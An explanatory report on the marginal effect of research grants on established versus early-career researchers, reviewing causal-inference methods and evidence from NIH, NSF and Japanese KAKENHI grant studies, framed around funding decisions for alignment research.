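# Who gains most from an additional research grant, and what this implies for alignment funding

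## What it means to gain from an additional grant

A research grant is an upfront payment for work whose results nobody can specify in advance. Usually a principal investigator, the researcher who will lead the work, submits a proposal. Other researchers score it, and the funder pays for proposals from the top of the ranking down until the budget runs out. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) built the modern version of this system just after the Second World War, and many funders now use a similar one. At the European Research Council (ERC), which runs Europe's largest competitive grant scheme, only about 10% of applications for senior researchers' grants succeed, according to *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024).

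Funders often have to choose between a professor with three grants and a postdoc with none. The professor will probably publish more over the next five years, but would probably have done so without the new grant, so the funder needs to know whose work the grant would change more. Funders of alignment research (research on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do) face this choice whenever they open a call to established academics. In this report, "established" means having a permanent or senior post and a record of earlier grants, and "early-career" means being in the first years after the doctorate or seeking a first independent grant. Studies define these groups differently.

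### The counterfactual, and three measures of gain

Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, imagine a scientist who wins a grant and within two years has trained three graduate students and published ten more articles. The grant's effect on her publishing is the difference between those ten articles and the number she would have published without it. Nobody can observe that second number, called the counterfactual, because she did win the grant.

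If she would have written eight of the articles without the grant, only the other two are additional. She might have written the eight on her salary alone, or another funder might have paid for them. In the second case, the grant displaced the other funder's money, which can now support somebody else. Research as a whole may therefore still grow, though possibly in a field that the first funder did not want to support.

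A funder choosing between two applicants also needs to know the effect of the marginal grant, meaning one more grant or the last one the funder can afford. Average output per grant can be a bad guide to this. A laboratory with four grants and twenty papers averages five papers per grant, but the fourth grant may have added only one paper.

Even if we know what would have happened without the grant, we can express a gain in three ways, and they can rank the same two people differently. The figures below are invented.

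| Over five years | Professor | Postdoc |
|---|---|---|
| Papers without the grant | 20 | 4 |
| Papers with the grant | 23 | 6 |
| Cost of the grant | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Absolute gain | 3 papers | 2 papers |
| Relative gain | 15% | 50% |
| Gain per $100,000 | 1 paper | 2 papers |

The professor gains more in absolute terms, but the postdoc gains more in relative terms and per dollar. If the postdoc's grant must also cover a salary and costs $300,000, the relative gain is still 50%, but the gain per $100,000 falls to two-thirds of a paper, which is less than the professor's. A funder with a fixed budget should care most about the gain per dollar, which many studies do not report. A large percentage gain can also be small in absolute terms. In *The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant*, Ghirelli, Havari and colleagues (2023) cite a study of Luxembourg professors whose output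 rose by 31% after a grant, which came to one extra publication.

The gain per dollar also depends on whether overhead is counted as a cost. According to *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return*, every dollar that an NIH grant spends directly on research comes with about 50 cents of overhead for the institution. Leaving out the overhead therefore makes the gain per dollar look about 50% larger than it is.

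### Why winners and losers are a poor comparison

The obvious way to estimate the counterfactual is to look at the applicants who lost. Suppose that winners average 15 papers in the five years after a call and losers average 9. Suppose also that the winners would have averaged 13 if the funder had turned them down. The gap of six papers then has two parts:

15 − 9 = (15 − 13) + (13 − 9)

The grant added two papers. The other four are there because reviewers picked people who would have published more anyway. The Research on Research Institute's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science funding holds true* reports that successful first-time applicants also had higher citation rates, which the institute attributes to better research being more likely to win funding.

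The severity of this problem depends on what reviewers reward. Carnehl and colleagues describe a model in which an applicant's "merit" can be the number of additional papers that the grant would make possible. Reviewers who could observe merit in that sense would fund the applicants whose output would increase most. Real panels use other criteria. The ERC's reviewers, for example, judge the excellence of the project and the investigator, and an excellent investigator may need the grant least.

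### How researchers estimate the counterfactual

The cleanest solution is to award grants by lottery. Azoulay and Li suggest a version that funders may find easier to accept, in which reviewers first remove the proposals below a quality bar and the funder then draws winners at random from the rest. A funder in New Zealand has run a lottery of this kind. Winners and losers differ only by luck, so the average difference in their later output estimates the effect of the grant. Researchers must still be able to trace the losers as well as the winners, and the draw has to be large enough for chance differences between the two groups to even out. The estimate covers only applicants who cleared the bar.

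**Regression discontinuity.** Most funders do not hold lotteries, but they do draw a funding line, and an applicant one point above it probably resembles an applicant one point below. Researchers take the review scores, plot later output against score on each side of the line, and measure the jump where the two curves meet it. Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik (2019), in *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*, write the effect as

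τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = c]

where X is the score, c is the funding line, and Y(1) and Y(0) are a researcher's output with and without the grant. The jump equals τ if average output, with the grant and without it, would otherwise change smoothly with the score at the line. The assumption fails if applicants or reviewers can nudge particular people across. One check is to look for a jump in output from before the application, where the grant cannot have had any effect.

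The design is "sharp" when everyone above the line gets the grant and nobody below it does. It is "fuzzy" when the chance of funding rises at the line by less than that, say from 20% to 80%. This can happen because many funders let staff fund proposals out of order, and in some schemes rejected applicants can reapply and win. Researchers then divide the jump in output by the jump in the chance of funding. If output rises by 0.6 papers and the chance by 0.6, the effect is one paper per grant. This works only if crossing the line affects output through the grant alone and makes nobody less likely to get a grant. The result applies to people whose funding the line decided. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, a study of NIH postdoctoral fellowships, concludes that regression discontinuity does not fit many funding schemes and calls for caution.

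**Matching and weighting.** Without scores, researchers can look for unfunded people who resemble the winners in field, career stage and past output. They either pair each winner with a similar person or give similar people more weight in the average. Unfunded researchers have no "before" and "after" a grant, so *A Double Bind* (2026), a study of social scientists, gave each one a randomly chosen pretend grant, with five years on either side. Matching assumes that nothing missing from the records affects both winning and later output. This is a strong assumption, because reviewers read the proposal, and a publication list does not show the quality of an idea. People who have never held a grant may also never have wanted one.

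**Difference-in-differences** compares the change in winners' output with the change in losers' output. If winners go from 10 papers to 14 while losers go from 6 to 8, the estimated effect is 4 − 2 = 2 papers. Winners may start out ahead, since the subtraction removes any fixed lead. The method relies on the "parallel trends" assumption. *A primer on optimal transport for causal inference with observational data* (2025) explains this as the assumption that the change among the untreated captures everything, apart from the treatment, that would have altered the outcome over time. The assumption fails if panels favour people whose careers are already accelerating. Similar trends in earlier years make it more believable but cannot prove it.

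The estimated effect of a grant also depends on whether gain is measured in absolute or relative terms. Suppose that a grant does nothing, and that winners go from 12 papers to 15 while losers go from 4 to 5, so both groups grow by 25%. An analyst who compares percentage growth finds no effect, but one who compares the number of papers added credits the grant with two extra papers. Grants that begin in different years complicate the estimate further. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026) warn in *Difference-in-Differences Designs* that practice can become ad hoc beyond the simple case of two groups and two periods.

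### Why an effect at the funding line is local

Regression discontinuity estimates the effect of a grant only for applicants at the funding line. The top-ranked applicant might gain far more than they do, or nothing at all, and this estimate cannot show which. *Joint Inference for the Regression Discontinuity Effect and Its External Validity* (2025) offers a partial solution, which is to test whether the effect changes with the score at the line. If it does not, the effect plausibly extends some way beyond the line.

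The ERC study shows how much this can matter, because Ghirelli and colleagues applied two designs to the same calls. They followed people who applied between 2007 and 2013 for up to nine years, covering both Starting Grants, for younger researchers, and Advanced Grants, for senior ones. At the funding line, they found no significant effect on the number of papers, papers in leading journals or citation measures for either type of grant, except for Starting Grants in physics. They also used difference-in-differences, which includes applicants far from the line, and found positive long-term effects in several fields, including chemistry and medicine. The top-ranked applicants seemed to drive these effects. Perhaps the best applicants make more of a grant. They may also have been rising faster already, which is why the team compared trends in the five years before the application. We can't infer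 much about seniority from either explanation, since a top-ranked Starting Grant winner is still a younger researcher.

Applicants near the funding cutoff are the right ones to study for a funder deciding whether to award a few more grants. IZA, the economics institute that published the paper, suggests in its summary that partial lotteries might suit these applicants. The effect of a grant near the cutoff is a much weaker guide to a new scheme that would attract different applicants.

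### Reasons to expect either result

One reason to expect established researchers to gain less is diminishing returns. A professor presumably spends the first grant on the best idea and the fourth on what remains, and has limited time to supervise the work. In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, an analysis of Canadian researchers, differences in funding accounted for at most 28% of the variation in scientific impact. Better researchers tend to attract more money, so even this weak relationship may overstate the effect of funding.

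The other reason is that established researchers can more easily find money elsewhere. Among applicants near the ERC's funding cutoff, winners' papers later acknowledged more EU funds than losers' papers did, but no more funds in total. The rejected applicants had apparently found other funders, although the data count distinct funds rather than amounts of money, and include co-authors' funds. Early-career researchers may not have other funders to turn to. Azoulay and Li write that junior scientists could not set up laboratories without grants, and that most universities can do little to support them otherwise.

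However, there are two reasons an established researcher might gain more. The same $100,000 produces more science in a laboratory that already has the right instruments and people who know how to use them. An established researcher may also have a team ready to start, while a newcomer spends the first year or two hiring. Because of that delay, a study that measures results for only three years will understate the newcomer's gain.

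A simple model shows how these forces trade off. Suppose a researcher publishes A√m papers, where m is money and A stands for skill, equipment and staff. The square root makes returns diminish, and one more dollar adds roughly A/(2√m) papers. If a professor has three times a postdoc's A and nine times the money, the professor publishes nine times as much, but both gain the same from the next dollar. With the same A, the professor would gain more than the postdoc if the professor had less than nine times the postdoc's money, and would gain less if the professor had more than that. A funder cannot tell from publication records alone which case applies.

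### What papers and citations leave out

Most evidence on grants counts papers or citations, and the two measures can give different results. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) applied difference-in-differences to education grants from the US National Science Foundation. Publications rose in all four divisions it covered, while citations per paper fell, clearly in three and less clearly in the fourth. The average can fall without anyone's work getting worse. If a researcher has two papers with 30 citations each and adds a third with 12, their average drops from 30 to 24, but their total rises from 60 to 72.

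An average also doesn't show how much the results of funded work vary. Azoulay and Li describe grants from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a US charity that tolerates early failure. Its investigators produced more very highly cited papers than comparable NIH grantees, and also more papers that hardly anyone cited. Counts of papers and citations leave out the students a grant trains, and they can miss whether it kept the winner in research. If a study drops the people who left research, the unsuccessful applicants who remain will be unusually determined, and the grant will look less useful than it was.

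Counting one researcher's output can also overstate what a field gains from a grant. If two applicants have the same idea and a grant lets one of them publish first, her record improves a good deal, but the field gets a result it would soon have had anyway.

Finally, a grant can redirect someone's work to a new topic. Azoulay and Li cite research by Myers suggesting that established scientists seldom switch topics for small sums, and that paying younger ones to enter a new area would be cheaper. Counting papers doesn't measure this change. If a professor moves from computer vision to alignment research and keeps publishing at the same rate, the measured gain is zero, just as it would be if the professor had taken the money and changed nothing.

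## NIH research grants and postdoctoral fellowships

Reviewers score both junior and senior applicants to the NIH, so the same method can be used to study both groups. Jacob and Lefgren (2007) did this in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, with applications from 1980 to 2000. The junior applicants applied for an F32, a fellowship for a postdoc working in a supervisor's laboratory. They were 32 on average, and only about 2% had received NIH money in the previous five years. The senior applicants applied for an R01, the NIH's standard research grant, worth about $1.7 million on average. They were 46 on average, and 78% had recent NIH money, so most were established researchers.

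The final sample has 13,462 fellowship applications and 54,742 R01 applications. The R01 applications came from only 18,135 people, or about three applications each.

### How review scores gave the comparison

Reviewers give each NIH application a priority score, where lower is better. Each of the NIH's institutes, such as the National Cancer Institute, has its own budget and therefore its own funding line, which moves from year to year. Jacob and Lefgren worked out where each line would have fallen if the institute had funded applications strictly in order of score. They subtracted the line from each applicant's score, which put every institute and year on one scale with the line at zero. Because there were dozens of separate lines, something else about applicants is unlikely to have changed at the same point. Applicants also could not aim for the line, because nobody knew where it would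 fall until the scores were in.

The funding line only partly determined who received an award. Among fellowship applicants who scored well enough, 26% never took up a fellowship, either because staff passed them over or because they declined it. Of the applicants who missed the line, 7% got one. Staff followed the ranking more closely for R01s, but unsuccessful applicants could revise a proposal and submit it again. Of those who scored well enough for an R01, 96% eventually got one. Of those who missed, the share who eventually got one is 24% in the paper's text and 48% in its results table. The 48% figure fits better with the 72% of all R01 applications in the sample that eventually succeeded.

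Jacob and Lefgren therefore used a fuzzy regression discontinuity design. After controlling for a smooth relationship between score and funding, they found that crossing the funding line raised the chance of getting a fellowship by 34 percentage points and the chance of eventually getting an R01 by 16 percentage points. For R01s, they also used the change at the line in how steeply the chance of funding rises with score. A better score hardly alters that chance for people who made the line, but it raises the chance of winning on a later attempt for those who missed it. If R01s increase output, then output should rise more steeply with score among those who missed the line.

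Resubmission also affects whom the R01 estimate covers. A researcher who loses, reapplies and wins would have received the grant whichever side of the line she first fell on, so the comparison cannot capture the grant's effect on her. The estimate is based on people who gave up or lost again. Jacob and Lefgren expect these people to gain somewhat less than other applicants near the line, since some gave up because they had other money or because their proposal had flaws they could not easily fix.

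The publication database listed authors by surname and initials, so it could confuse researchers with similar names. To limit this problem, Jacob and Lefgren kept only applicants with uncommon surnames, about 45% of the total. They also checked roughly 2,000 applicants by hand and used the results to correct the averages for namesakes' papers counted by mistake.

### What the grants added

| In the five years after applying | Fellowship (F32) | Research grant (R01) |
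|---|---|---|
| Papers by unsuccessful applicants | 4.56 | 14.50 |
| Extra papers, from the funding line | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 95% interval | 0.06 to 1.66 | −1.07 to 2.77 |
| Relative gain | 19% | 6% |
| Extra papers, from ordinary regression | 0.65 | 1.18 |

The ordinary regression compares all winners with all losers, controlling for their scores, backgrounds and earlier output. Using both methods, Jacob and Lefgren estimate that either grant adds about one paper, an increase of roughly 20% for fellows and 7% for R01 holders.

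The two groups gained almost exactly the same amount in absolute terms. The study supports the idea that junior researchers gain more only if gain is measured in relative terms or per dollar.

Even the difference in relative gain is uncertain. The R01 interval extends up to a 19% gain, the central estimate for fellowships. The gap between the two estimates is 13 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11 if we treat them as independent, so chance could easily produce it. Ordinary regression gives gains of 14% and 8%, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. But, like matching, it assumes that the records include everything important about the applicants.

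The R01 estimate also did badly when Jacob and Lefgren applied the same method to output from before the application. It showed R01 winners with 5.5 fewer papers than comparable losers over the previous ten years, on a base of about 25. The main estimate adjusts for earlier output, but without adjusting for any applicant characteristics, it falls from 0.85 to −2.3 papers. Jacob and Lefgren conclude that the funding-line figure is probably too low and the ordinary regression too high, so the true effect lies between them. Other ways of fitting the curve between score and output give R01 effects from about −0.3 to 1.5 papers, while the fellowship estimate stays positive, at 0.7 to 1.9.

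Other outcomes show a similar pattern. Fellows gained about 23 citations on a base of 200, and R01 winners about 38 on a base of 485, but neither gain is distinguishable from zero. R01 winners may have published 0.6 more first-author papers on a base of 2.7, although this result is borderline. The fellowship effect seems to have lasted, since fellows published about 1.2 more papers in years six to ten on a base of 5.8, though this estimate is also quite uncertain.

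Jacob and Lefgren also asked whether a grant redirects research towards the funder's field. For each institute, they calculated what share of its grantees' articles appeared in each journal. The *Journal of Biological Chemistry*, for example, published 4.9% of the articles by grantees of the heart, lung and blood institute. They then averaged these shares over each applicant's papers, so applicants score higher if they publish in the journals where the institute's grantees usually publish.

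In ordinary regressions, a fellowship raised this measure by 9% and an R01 by 8%. At the funding line, the fellowship effect was about 7%, with a standard error larger than the effect, and the R01 effect was slightly negative. Jacob and Lefgren conclude that fellowships shift the direction of research, which is plausible, but the funding-line evidence for it is weak. All these applicants had chosen to apply to the institute, so the grant may have kept some of them on a topic they already worked on. A funder hoping to draw people from another field would need a larger change.

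### Papers per dollar

At $1.7 million each, R01s added about 0.05 papers per $100,000. Jacob and Lefgren do not give an average cost for fellowships, but Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, report an average cost of $48,998 per F32 award in 2008. If that covers the whole fellowship, the gain is about 1.8 papers per $100,000. If it covers one year of a three-year fellowship, the gain is about 0.6. Either way, fellowships produced more than ten times as many extra papers per dollar. With the lower fellowship figure and ordinary regression estimates, the ratio is still about six.

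These ratios are rough, because the cost figures come from different years and the intervals are wide enough to reverse the ranking. An R01 adds 0.16 papers per $100,000 at the top of its interval, while a three-year fellowship adds 0.04 at the bottom of its interval.

A more serious problem is that the two grants pay for different things. A fellow works in a supervisor's laboratory, where other grants may pay for the equipment and materials, so the cost of the fellowship understates the cost of the fellow's research. An R01 can pay for equipment, graduate students, postdocs and staff. Jacob and Lefgren count only papers that carry the applicant's name, so they miss anything the students, postdocs and staff publish without the principal investigator. That omission could be large. Sattari, Bae and colleagues (2022), in *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output*, linked records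 of people employed on research projects to biomedical publications and found that NIH funding had its largest effects on papers that did not include the principal investigator. The per-dollar advantage of fellowships is therefore probably smaller than these figures suggest, though nobody has estimated by how much.

### R01 applicants under 45

Fellowships and R01s differ in both the kind of grant and the applicants' career stage, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. Jacob and Lefgren therefore also compared younger and older applicants for the same grant. An R01 was associated with 78 extra citations for applicants under 45, but only 15 for older ones. In years six to ten, younger winners also received about $322,000 more NIH money than comparable unsuccessful applicants, while older winners received $163,000 more. The two groups differed much less in papers. With credit for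 each paper divided among its authors, the gain was 0.39 papers for the younger group and 0.30 for the older one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.24).

These results come from ordinary regression, because the funding-line estimates were too imprecise to split by age. They are also among 40 comparisons by period, sex, age, degree and department, about two of which should look significant by chance. The age gap in citations is too large to dismiss as chance, but the use of ordinary regression is a bigger problem. Among people with the same first score, those who eventually hold the grant include some who resubmitted successfully, and they are likely to be stronger researchers. If this selection is stronger among younger applicants, it would create an age gap even if the grant helped everyone equally.

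An applicant of 44 may already have run a laboratory for ten years, so the younger group is not early-career in the usual sense. Jacob and Lefgren split the fellowship applicants at age 30, and the older group had the larger gain in papers, although this difference could also be due to chance.

### Did the losers find other money?

Jacob and Lefgren suggest that R01s may have had little effect because research funding works like a competitive market. Suppose many funders all know how able each researcher is and what other money she has, and all want to put their money where it will add the most. They will move money around until the next dollar would add the same amount in every funded laboratory. If the NIH then turns down a good researcher, another funder will step in because the next dollar would add more in her laboratory than elsewhere. She ends up with the same budget as if she had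 won, so in this model winning a particular grant doesn't matter, even though money matters a great deal to research.

The effect of a grant on the winner's output is roughly the extra money she ends up with multiplied by what each extra dollar adds. A gain of 0.85 papers from a $1.7 million grant could mean that each dollar added very little or that the winners had little more money than the losers, and we can't tell which from the paper counts alone. If losers replaced 90% of the grant from other sources, winners had only $170,000 more, and the gain would be half a paper per $100,000, close to the lower of the two fellowship figures.

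Displacement should be weaker where there are few funders, as in Norway, and where funders have different aims or different information about applicants. The model explains less well why fellows should gain more in relative terms, because people who miss out on an F32 also have alternatives. According to Heggeness and colleagues, they can often take a postdoc position on a supervisor's grant or apply to a foundation.

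Jacob and Lefgren looked for displacement in records from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the other large US public funder of basic research. R01 winners received about $22,000 less from the NSF than comparable losers, just over 1% of the value of an R01. The paper's text dates this gap to the first five years after the application, but its results table dates it to years six to ten. NSF records were unlikely to show much displacement, since only about 8% of R01 applicants received any NSF money in the first five years. Jacob and Lefgren reasonably call the figure a lower bound on displacement. But they also found that winners received $649,000 more from the NIH in years six to ten, which is hard to reconcile with losers quickly catching up.

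Jacob and Lefgren's other test used the acknowledgments in published papers. They randomly selected 500 applicants to three large institutes and picked two papers by each, published three to five years after the application. This gave 840 papers linked to 517 applications. About 82% of unsuccessful applicants' papers named at least one funder, and winning a grant made almost no difference to this share. They interpret this as a sign that valuable projects get funded even when a particular application fails.

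The same data give less support to the idea that losers replaced the grant with other funding. Winners' papers acknowledged 0.33 more NIH grants on average. If losers had fully replaced these grants, their papers should have acknowledged about 0.33 more sources from outside the NIH, but they acknowledged only 0.08 more. This suggests that other funders replaced about a quarter of the missing NIH grants, though the sample is too small to rule out either full replacement or none. The test also counts sources rather than dollars, and it covers only published papers, so it misses projects that ended for lack of money.

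Unsuccessful applicants may keep their projects going more through co-authors' grants than through money from rival funders. Papers that reported any funding listed 2.9 sources on average, so a co-author's grant could often be enough to complete a project. In that case the applicant has not won new money, and the co-author has less to spend on other work.

*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024), a study of NIH funding, reports that every principal investigator interviewed said an R01 had few good substitutes or none. Investigators have an interest in saying so, but their answers are still evidence against near-complete displacement. A small R01 effect could also result from diminishing returns, since most applicants already had NIH money, or from leaving out papers by students and staff.

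### One applicant and the whole budget

The NIH budget may achieve a lot even if winning a grant has little effect on an applicant near the funding line. Suppose two laboratories need money, and the NIH and a foundation can each fund one. The foundation funds whichever laboratory the NIH turns down. Both laboratories do their research either way, so a comparison of NIH winners and losers finds no effect. Without the NIH grant, though, one laboratory would have to close.

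Jacob and Lefgren make this point themselves, and note that their method cannot measure the wider benefit. Measuring it requires comparing fields or whole budgets. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues used quirks in the NIH's peer-review rules that gave some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. They found that extra NIH funding led to more patents by private companies. Because they compared whole areas, their result counts the output of both the researcher who gets a grant and any researcher in the same area who would otherwise have had the money.

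In *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, Matt Clancy and co-authors looked at the lowest-scoring 40% of NIH grants from 1980 to 2007, which a much smaller budget would have cut. More than half of the new drugs they studied, all approved this century, had patents citing at least one paper those grants funded. Fourteen had patents that directly acknowledged support from such grants. This is weaker evidence than the patent study, because a citation doesn't show that the drug depended on the paper, or that the researchers couldn't have found other money. It does suggest that grants near the bottom of the funded range supported work that others used.

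Funders can use the effect on one applicant to choose between applicants, and the system-wide effect to decide how large the budget should be.

### What later studies changed

Jacob and Lefgren published the R01 and fellowship results as separate papers in 2011. The fellowship paper, *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, again reports about one extra paper and a 20% gain. It uses the same applications, so it is not a replication. Later work has mostly used other methods or measured other outcomes.

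Heggeness and colleagues challenge the fellowship estimate most directly. They studied F32 applicants from 1996 to 2008 and found that 12.3% of funding decisions went against the order of the scores. They also point out that institutes decide in several rounds a year, whereas Jacob and Lefgren used one funding cutoff for each institute and year. Heggeness and colleagues conclude that regression discontinuity is invalid for these fellowships, in line with the general warning in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*.

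This criticism seems too strong. A fuzzy design allows for staff who depart from the ranking, and Jacob and Lefgren still found that the chance of funding jumped by 34 percentage points at the line. However, drawing the line in the wrong place for some rounds does blur the comparison and makes the result depend more on how one fits the curve. The criticism applies less to R01s. *Does Peer Review Identify the Best Science?* notes that staff use much more discretion over fellowships than over research grants, and Jacob and Lefgren had dropped the institutes and years in which R01 awards strayed furthest from the ranking.

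Heggeness and colleagues instead matched fellowship winners with unsuccessful applicants who had similar scores and backgrounds. They found that a fellowship raised the chance of later winning an NIH research award by 4.0 to 6.3 percentage points, and the chance of winning an R01 or its equivalent by 2.6 to 4.6 points. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (2018), an earlier version of the study, reported larger gains of 6.3 to 8.2 and 4.6 to 6.1 points, respectively.

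Jacob and Lefgren's 2007 paper found no effect of fellowships on the amount of NIH money received in years six to ten. But when Jacob and Lefgren treated winners and losers with the same measured characteristics as comparable, they, like Heggeness and colleagues, found a gain of about 4 percentage points in the chance of later NIH funding. The gain nearly vanished when they relied on the funding line, but that estimate was very imprecise. The disagreement between the two studies is therefore mainly about which assumption to trust. Heggeness and colleagues did not measure papers, so the estimate of 0.86 extra papers rests only on Jacob and Lefgren's work.

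*Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) reports a different result. It compared junior NIH applicants who narrowly missed funding with those who narrowly won it. Among those who stayed in research, the ones who had missed funding later did better. Some of this difference is selection, because weaker applicants were presumably more likely to leave if they had missed funding, but the study concludes that selection does not explain all of it. The finding counts against the idea that a first grant does most for a junior researcher's later work, though a grant could still keep people in research who would otherwise leave.

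Conditions at the NIH have also changed since 2000. About 32% of the scored R01 applications in Jacob and Lefgren's records won funding at the first decision. *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*, by AONL, an association of nurse leaders, reports that the funding rate fell in a single year from 26% to 19% for investigators within ten years of their degree, and from 27% to 20% for established ones. These rates are per investigator rather than per application, so they are not strictly comparable with the older figure. Still, someone who narrowly misses an R01 now may well be a stronger applicant than the typical near miss of the 1980s, and may find it harder to get other money if the same applicants are turning to other funders. Repeating the study on new applications will be difficult because the NIH has moved away from fixed funding lines, a change that *The end of the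 payline*, by Rock, describes for laboratories.

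## Grants to economists in the United States and Japan

Junior and senior applicants to the NIH sought different kinds of grant, but economists can apply to the NSF for the same kind throughout their careers. Arora and Gambardella (1996), in *The Impact Of NSF Support For Basic Research In Economics*, used this to look for differences by career stage. They had records of 1,473 applications from 1985 to 1990. The NSF funded 414 of them, with an average grant of about $91,000.

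### How Arora and Gambardella measured output

Arora and Gambardella weighted each paper by its journal, using an existing citation-based ranking of 50 economics journals. The weights ranged from 100 for the *Journal of Economic Literature* to 2.29 for the *Journal of Development Economics*, and a paper in any other journal counted as 1. They then divided the weight by the number of authors, so an *American Economic Review* article earned a sole author 34 units and each of two authors 17. Some weights look odd today. For example, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, now among the most selective journals in the field, counted for about half as much as *Economica*.

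This measure describes individual economists better than it describes economics as a whole. As Arora and Gambardella point out, journals have limited space, so total output measured this way can't grow much however the NSF divides its money.

Winners averaged 109 units in the five years before applying and 101 in the five years after. Losers averaged 51 in both periods. In a simple difference-in-differences calculation, winning a grant would therefore appear to reduce an economist's output by about 7 units. A more likely explanation is that the NSF tended to fund people after an unusually productive spell, and their output then fell back towards its normal level. Arora and Gambardella found this pattern throughout their data.

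The first analysis matched male applicants on career stage, reviewer score, past output and whether they worked at an elite institution, which left 32 groups with enough winners and losers to compare. Winners' output grew more than losers' in 20 groups and less in 12. The difference was significant at the 10% level in five groups, four of them in the winners' favour. Chance alone would produce about three significant differences. Only one of those four groups consisted of recent PhDs, and two consisted of economists at least 16 years past the doctorate. The matching therefore gives no sign of a larger gain early in a career, although the groups were small enough that a real one could have been missed.

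### Recent PhDs and the $10,000 example

The evidence for an early-career advantage comes from regressions. In the table below, the gain from winning is the difference in output between winners and unsuccessful applicants, after adjusting for past output, type of institution and other characteristics. The elasticity describes how output varied with grant size among winners only.

| Years since the PhD | Gain from winning | Elasticity (standard error) |
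|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 60% | 0.73 (0.22) |
| 6 to 10 | 40% | 0.05 (0.19) |
| 11 to 15 | 28% | −0.08 (0.22) |
| 16 or more | 6% | 0.19 (0.15) |

An elasticity of 0.73 means that a 1% larger grant goes with about 0.73% more output, so doubling the grant would raise output by about two-thirds. The average recent PhD in the sample had a grant of $69,000 and produced 122 units. Another $10,000 would make that grant 14.5% larger and raise output by 10.6% (14.5% × 0.73), or 13 units, roughly one sole-authored paper in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*. For an economist at least 16 years past the PhD, the same $10,000 would add about 2 units. The senior elasticity is slightly above the two mid-career ones, but none of the three is distinguishable from zero.

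The estimate that the next $10,000 adds 13 units looks too high compared with the gain from winning a grant at all. Arora and Gambardella estimate that a typical recent PhD would have produced 46 fewer units without the grant, which is less than 7 units per $10,000, or about half as much. Small grants may not be much use, but the recent PhDs with larger grants may also have had better or more ambitious projects. Their output also rose with the amount they had requested, with an elasticity of 0.86, and a request twice as large brought a grant about 80% larger. Because requests and grants moved together so closely, we can't tell how much of the extra output came from the money.

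The winners were also probably abler than the losers to begin with, as Arora and Gambardella acknowledge. On the NSF's scale, where 1 is the best score, winners averaged 1.93 and losers 2.78, and the regression that estimates the gain from winning doesn't adjust for these scores. It does adjust for past publications, but these are a weaker guide to ability for somebody who has just finished a doctorate. Recent PhDs with 10% more past output had only about 3% more later output, compared with 6% to 7% more at the other career stages. The adjustment therefore removes less of the difference in ability among recent PhDs, and they could appear to gain most even if the grant helped everyone equally. The evidence for a larger citation gain among R01 applicants under 45 has the same weakness.

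The applicants at each stage may also differ in ways the records don't show. Arora and Gambardella suggest that only "stars" may apply soon after the doctorate, and that people who have had little success may stop applying later. They also had no data on applicants' other funding, so their estimates combine the effect of the NSF's money with that of any other funding it attracted or replaced.

The published version, *The Impact of NSF Support for Basic Research In Economics* (2005), again describes the effect as modest except for more junior scholars. Ding and Moreira (2025), in *Funding and productivity*, studied NSF grants in economics and the other social sciences and found that the estimates depend on the choice of model and on how one handles selection and timing. Recent PhDs may well gain more than senior researchers, but Arora and Gambardella's 60% is probably too high.

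### Japanese economists near the funding line

In *Heterogenous Impacts of National Research Grants on Academic Productivity*, Onishi and Owan (2020) dealt better with differences in applicants' ability. They studied economists who applied between 2005 and 2012 for KAKENHI grants, Japan's main competitive research funding, managed by the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science (JSPS). Usually three or four reviewers score each proposal without knowing where the funding line will fall. A committee then makes the awards and sometimes changes the order of proposals near the line.

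Onishi and Owan therefore applied a fuzzy regression discontinuity design to 7,145 applications, and again to the 2,350 closest to the cutoff. A one-point change in a single reviewer's score could have moved most applicants in this smaller sample across the cutoff.

A grant raised the number of papers over the next six years by 10% in the full sample and 15% near the funding line. It raised citations by 20% and 26%, respectively. Onishi and Owan treat differences in logarithms as percentages, which understates larger gains, so the 26% corresponds to a gain of about 30%. The more detailed results below use the exact conversion.

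The 15% gain in papers was small in absolute terms. Most unsuccessful applicants had at most one paper over those six years in Scopus, the publication database Onishi and Owan used, so for most people the gain was a fraction of a paper. Scopus leaves out nearly all papers in Japanese, which are common in economic history and economic policy, so the true number of extra papers could be higher.

Onishi and Owan probably overestimate the gains because they dropped unsuccessful applications by anyone who won a grant within three years. They did this because otherwise many of the same person's papers would count on both sides of the comparison. But 30% to 40% of people who narrowly missed a grant won one the following year, so the rule excluded many of them. Those who remained in the comparison group had kept losing or stopped applying, and they are probably weaker researchers on average than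 all those who narrowly missed.

Dropping the losers who soon won a grant might also explain why people just above the line were more likely than those just below it to have held a KAKENHI grant before. This surprised Onishi and Owan, because it shouldn't happen if the two groups differ only by luck. They suspect that reviewers favoured previous winners, or that too few applicants fell just below the line to draw the curve accurately. The gain in citations stayed at 26% to 30% when they corrected for the imbalance, for example by looking only at first-time applicants, but those checks still exclude the losers who soon won a grant.

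Even if the true gains are somewhat smaller, they could plausibly exceed the 7% rise in papers for NIH R01 winners, because unsuccessful KAKENHI applicants had fewer funding alternatives. In a government survey that Onishi and Owan cite, 94% of respondents named KAKENHI as their primary source of research funding. Unsuccessful applicants could still join a colleague's KAKENHI project as co-investigators, however. In the study's final report, *Basic Research Regarding the Effect of Kakenhi on Research Productivity* (2021), Owan notes that a stricter estimate would require data on applicants' other funding.

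### Why young scientists' grants look three times as effective

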